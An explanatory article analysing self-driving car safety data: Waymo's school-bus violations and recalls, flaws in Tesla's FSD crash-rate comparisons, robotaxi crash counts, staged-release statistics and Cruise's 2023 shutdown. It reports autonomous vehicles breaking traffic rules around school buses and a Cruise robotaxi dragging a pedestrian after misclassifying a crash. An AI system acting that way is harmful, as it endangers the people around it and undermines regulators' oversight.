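A Waymo that drives past a stopped school bus usually hits nobody, so the trip counts as a success in injury statistics. Austin's school district recorded at least 19 such violations in autumn 2025. Waymo changed its software in November and formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December, but the district kept recording violations after the update. The National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation in January 2026.

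Nineteen passes without an injury are weak evidence about the danger to children, since they rule out, with 95% confidence, only an injury rate above about one in seven passes. Children step out from behind school buses, so regulators treat the behaviour as a defect and don't need to wait for a child to be hit.

Waymo's earlier recalls also followed crashes that added little to injury figures. In February 2024 it recalled 444 vehicles after two of its cars, which had the same fault, hit the same badly towed pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other. Four months later, it recalled 672 vehicles after one hit a telephone pole. A recall of 1,212 vehicles in May 2025 followed 16 minor collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. Waymo fixed these faults with software updates, without taking the fleet off the road.

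Injury figures also leave out incidents in which cars block emergency services. Senator Markey's office (2026) cites a Texas news report about five Waymos that got in the way of first responders during a shooting.

### Tesla's claim of seven times fewer crashes

Tesla publishes crash rates for supervised FSD in North America. Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) reports 715 major collisions over 3.6 billion miles, or one per 5.1 million miles. Tesla's estimate for the average American vehicle was one per 699,000 miles, which makes FSD look 7.3 times as safe. Later figures, in Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*, widened the gap to about eight:

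| Driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| FSD with a supervising driver | 5.3 million |
| Teslas driven by hand, with active safety features | 2.2 million |
| Average US vehicle, by Tesla's estimate | 660,000 |

Active safety features include automatic emergency braking. By Tesla's own figures, a Tesla driven by hand goes 3.3 times as far between major collisions as the average vehicle. FSD accounts for only the remaining factor of 2.4, so it is wrong to credit FSD with the whole difference, even if every figure in the table is correct.

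The bottom row compares different kinds of crashes. Tesla counts its own collisions as major mainly when an airbag or similar device deploys. For the average vehicle, it uses federal data on crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle had to be towed, which it considers the closest match. Many of those crashes are too mild to set off an airbag. Reuters' *Tesla’s AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech* found that this mismatch inflated Tesla's claim about threefold, and that the same federal data show which crashes involved airbag deployments. According to Electrek, when Marco Benedetti of the University of Michigan used only airbag crashes for both groups, Tesla's advertised factor of ten fell to roughly three.

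If the mismatch is threefold, the average American vehicle has an airbag crash about every two million miles, nearly matching the 2.2 million for a Tesla driven manually. This is odd because the average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average vehicle 12.8, and newer cars generally crash less. Tesla owners may crash more than other people in similar cars. Or they may use FSD for the easy driving and handle the difficult parts themselves, which would make manual driving in a Tesla look worse than it is, and FSD look better.

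### Comparing Teslas with Teslas

Tesla considers the comparison within its own fleet the most direct one, and it does avoid the mismatch in crash definitions. In its European dashboard, Tesla also separates the results by road type. FSD had fewer major collisions than manual driving with active safety features, ranging from 40% fewer on local streets to 69% fewer on arterial roads.

Combining highway miles with other miles can make a system look safer than it does on either type of road. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman quotes figures from Tesla's 2025 report that make FSD 5.9 times as safe as the average vehicle on highways. Tesla claimed a factor of five on other roads, yet the combined figure was seven. The combined figure can exceed both because FSD drove about 64% of its miles on highways, where all vehicles have fewer crashes per mile, while Tesla's figures imply only about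 42% for the average vehicle.

Tesla acknowledges that its data do not control for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that drivers choose when to use FSD. In an example from Koopman, FSD switches off in the glare of a low sun, the driver handles the dangerous minutes, and any crash in them is counted as a manual-driving crash.

Tesla's rule of attributing a crash to FSD only if FSD was on in the last five seconds before impact can distort the comparison in the same way. Suppose FSD and manual driving would each have 100 crashes over the same distance, but in 20 of the FSD crashes the driver takes over more than five seconds before impact. Tesla would count those 20 as manual crashes, recording 80 for FSD and 120 for manual driving. FSD would appear to have 33% fewer crashes even though the true rates are equal. The figure of 20 is deliberately high, since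 few drivers take over that early and still crash.

Tesla could avoid both problems by comparing cars instead of driving modes. It gives free trials of FSD, so it could offer them to a random half of eligible owners and compare all crashes in the two groups, whether a person or the software was driving. Easy miles, careful owners and late takeovers would then affect both groups equally.

Koopman also points out that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it, and he knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data. Tesla publishes no death rate for FSD. He concludes that a fair comparison might show FSD to be either safer or more dangerous than manual driving. That seems slightly too pessimistic given how consistent the gap between the two is across types of road, but nobody can say how much of that gap comes from the software.

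EVwire reports that the advantage of Tesla's FSD over manual driving in Europe fell from 5.2 times after 65 million kilometres to 4.1 times after 102 million. If the manual collision rate stayed the same, the advantage over the added 37 million kilometres was only about three times. Collisions are so rare over such distances that the drop may be due to chance, and the first figure was unreliable for the same reason.

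Even a perfect comparison would measure the software and its driver together. Two former Tesla employees told Reuters they had seen clips of drivers taking over at the last second because FSD had failed to recognise pedestrians in crosswalks. By preventing crashes, those drivers improved FSD's crash record.

### The senators' request

In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA to ask whether it had ever evaluated Tesla's claims or requested the data behind them. They also wanted companies to report mileage, road type and failures that do not cause a crash. NHTSA said it was reviewing the letter (Kirkham, 2026, *US senators ask for review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' safety data*). Reuters had asked NHTSA about the same claims in May, and the agency referred the question to the Federal Trade Commission, which declined to comment.

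Federal crash reports offer some outside evidence, but they don't give a crash rate. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes filings on three more fatal crashes in which one of Tesla's driver-assistance systems was reported as engaged. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 950 airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance between January and September 2026, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier. It argues that crashes grew faster than miles. City driving rose from 36% to 42% of FSD's miles, which explains part of the increase. At the crash rates Tesla published in 2025, however, that shift would raise the average rate by only about 8%, so most of the increase must come from more miles, worse performance or better reporting.

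### Robotaxis with a monitor on board

Tesla's robotaxis started carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee on board to intervene. By mid-January 2026 they had been in 14 reported crashes over an estimated 800,000 miles, or one per 57,000 miles, according to Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers*. The article concludes that they crashed about four times as often as human drivers. Jacobs' *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* used an earlier count of nine crashes and concluded that they crashed nearly ten times as often.

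The ratio depends mostly on the human figure. The table compares the same 14 crashes with several of them:

| Human figure | Miles per event | How crash-prone the robotaxis look |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crashes | 533,000 | 9.3 times |
| Vehicles in police-reported crashes | 301,000 | 5.3 times |
| Minor collisions, by Tesla's estimate | 229,000 | 4.0 times |
| Vehicles in all crashes, by NSC's estimate | 141,000 | 2.5 times |
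| The same, without the robotaxis' slightest contacts | 141,000 | 1.5 times |

The last row assumes that 41% of the robotaxis' crashes changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour, the same share as in Waymo's reported crashes. People rarely report such contacts. With so few crashes, a ratio of 1.5 could easily be due to chance, and city streets have more crashes per mile than the national average, so the count doesn't show that the robotaxis were worse than human drivers. It isn't reassuring either, because employees were on board to prevent crashes.

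Raw crash counts can be misleading. Waymo has 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, yet Dagens gives it one reported crash per 98,000 miles, more than twice the rate Tesla estimates for human drivers.

Comparing the two companies' raw crash counts is also unreliable, because NHTSA changed its reporting rules in June 2025, days before Tesla's service opened. Waymo (2025) explains that companies no longer have to report a crash with less than $1,000 of damage and no injuries if another vehicle hit theirs, but they still do if their own car did the hitting. Most of Waymo's 127 million miles in that comparison were driven under the older, broader rule, so the comparison favors Tesla. Waymo has stopped comparing minor crashes with figures for human drivers, since no human data follow the new rule.

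### Tesla's driverless record

Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. By the end of September its cars had driven nearly two million miles without them, and Motorhead counts 24 driverless crashes in federal reports. Some of those crashes had already happened when Tesla announced in July that it had gone 380,000 miles without a "notable" incident.

The fleet's crash rate per mile roughly halved in August and September, although 15 of the 24 crashes happened in those months and Motorhead describes a surge. Up to the end of July, the fleet had nine crashes in perhaps 450,000 miles, or one per 50,000. Over the next two months, it had 15 in about 1.5 million miles, or one per 100,000.

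Many of the crashes were trivial. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) lists eight crashes involving Cybercabs, four of them driverless, including a pothole hit at 5 miles per hour and contact with an SUV at 0.4 miles per hour. But speed alone doesn't determine severity, since one crash in Austin at 5 miles per hour sent somebody to hospital. Another crash, in Florida, happened at 53 miles per hour, and its injuries are listed as unknown.

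Injury crashes allow a fairer comparison. If the one that Motorhead mentions was Tesla's only driverless injury crash by the end of September, the upper bound on its rate is about 2.4 per million miles. That is below Waymo's benchmark of 3.25 for human drivers in Austin, where Tesla did most of its driverless driving. This is promising, but the benchmark is weighted towards the streets that Waymo uses, and Tesla's streets may be easier to drive. Waymo's own rate in Austin is 0.52, and Tesla has driven far too few miles without a driver to show whether it is as good.

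Crashes under remote control make it harder to decide what counts as a software failure. Motorhead found five crashes, some with a monitor on board and some without, in which a remote employee was driving a Tesla robotaxi. In four of them, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. In one, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, the remote driver steered the car up a kerb and into a metal fence. More than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox include no such crash, because their remote staff advise the software instead of driving. The five Tesla crashes belong in the service's record, since a crash matters to passengers whoever is driving, but they are weaker evidence of how well the software drives.

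Loynds also notes that every remote takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision. That is bound to be true, because takeovers that went well do not produce crash reports.

### Releasing in stages

A company can use the results of each stage of a release to decide whether to start the next. The table gives the number of miles a fleet would have to drive without an event to show, with 95% confidence, that it does no worse than human drivers. It uses Waymo's benchmarks for injuries and airbag deployments, and the latest national rate for deaths. The pilot has 100 cars that each drive 150 miles a day, while the large fleet drives four million miles a week, roughly what Waymo's did in mid-2026.

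| Event | Miles without one | Pilot | Large fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 800,000 | 8 weeks | 1 day |
| Airbag deployment | 1.9 million | 4 months | 3 days |
| Serious injury or death | 14 million | 2.6 years | 4 weeks |
| Death | 294 million | 54 years | 17 months |

A pilot can therefore show within a few months whether a system injures people far too often. At twice the human rate, the 100 cars would have an injury crash about every nine days. Serious injuries are too rare for the pilot to measure their rate in any reasonable time, so the company has to expand before it knows that rate. It can limit the risk by expanding only as far as the results on more common events justify.

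Waymo followed this pattern fairly closely. It opened its driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020 and spent years there and in San Francisco before growing rapidly. It added airports and motorways later. Its recent expansion is less cautious because it now enters new cities well before it has local results, though it can draw on a long record elsewhere.

Tesla has moved much faster. It started to remove the monitors in January 2026, when it had fewer than 50 robotaxis and had driven about 800,000 miles. By the table, that distance is just enough to test the rate of injury crashes, and only if there are none. Monitored miles are also weak evidence of how the car would drive without a monitor. By December, Tesla offered driverless rides in eight cities. It did restrict the service at first, with an 11 p.m. curfew in Austin that it has since lifted.

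Results from the first city help predict results in later cities only if the company prepares those cities in the same way. Four former employees told Reuters that Tesla staff had worked long hours mapping routes and training the software on particular hazards before public displays such as the Austin launch. They said Tesla could not do this on a large scale. If they are right, good results in Austin are weaker evidence about the next city than we might expect from the shared software.

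### Cruise's withdrawal in 2023

Cruise also expanded in stages, each with California's approval. In August 2023 the state allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. About a week later, one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and the state asked the company to halve its fleet during the state's investigation.

The 2 October crash that ended Cruise's service involved a situation that almost never occurs in ordinary driving. A human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision, and the car tried to pull over with her trapped underneath. Pulling over is sensible after most minor crashes, and a pilot program could run for years without revealing that it is the wrong response to a crash like this one.

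Staged release is supposed to contain that kind of failure. Cruise had only a few hundred driverless cars on the road, and California could order them to stop. But Cruise did not clearly tell regulators that its car had dragged the woman, and the rest of the fleet, which had the same fault, kept carrying passengers for three weeks after the crash. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise withdrew its driverless cars across the country two days later. In November, it recalled 950 vehicles to correct the software.
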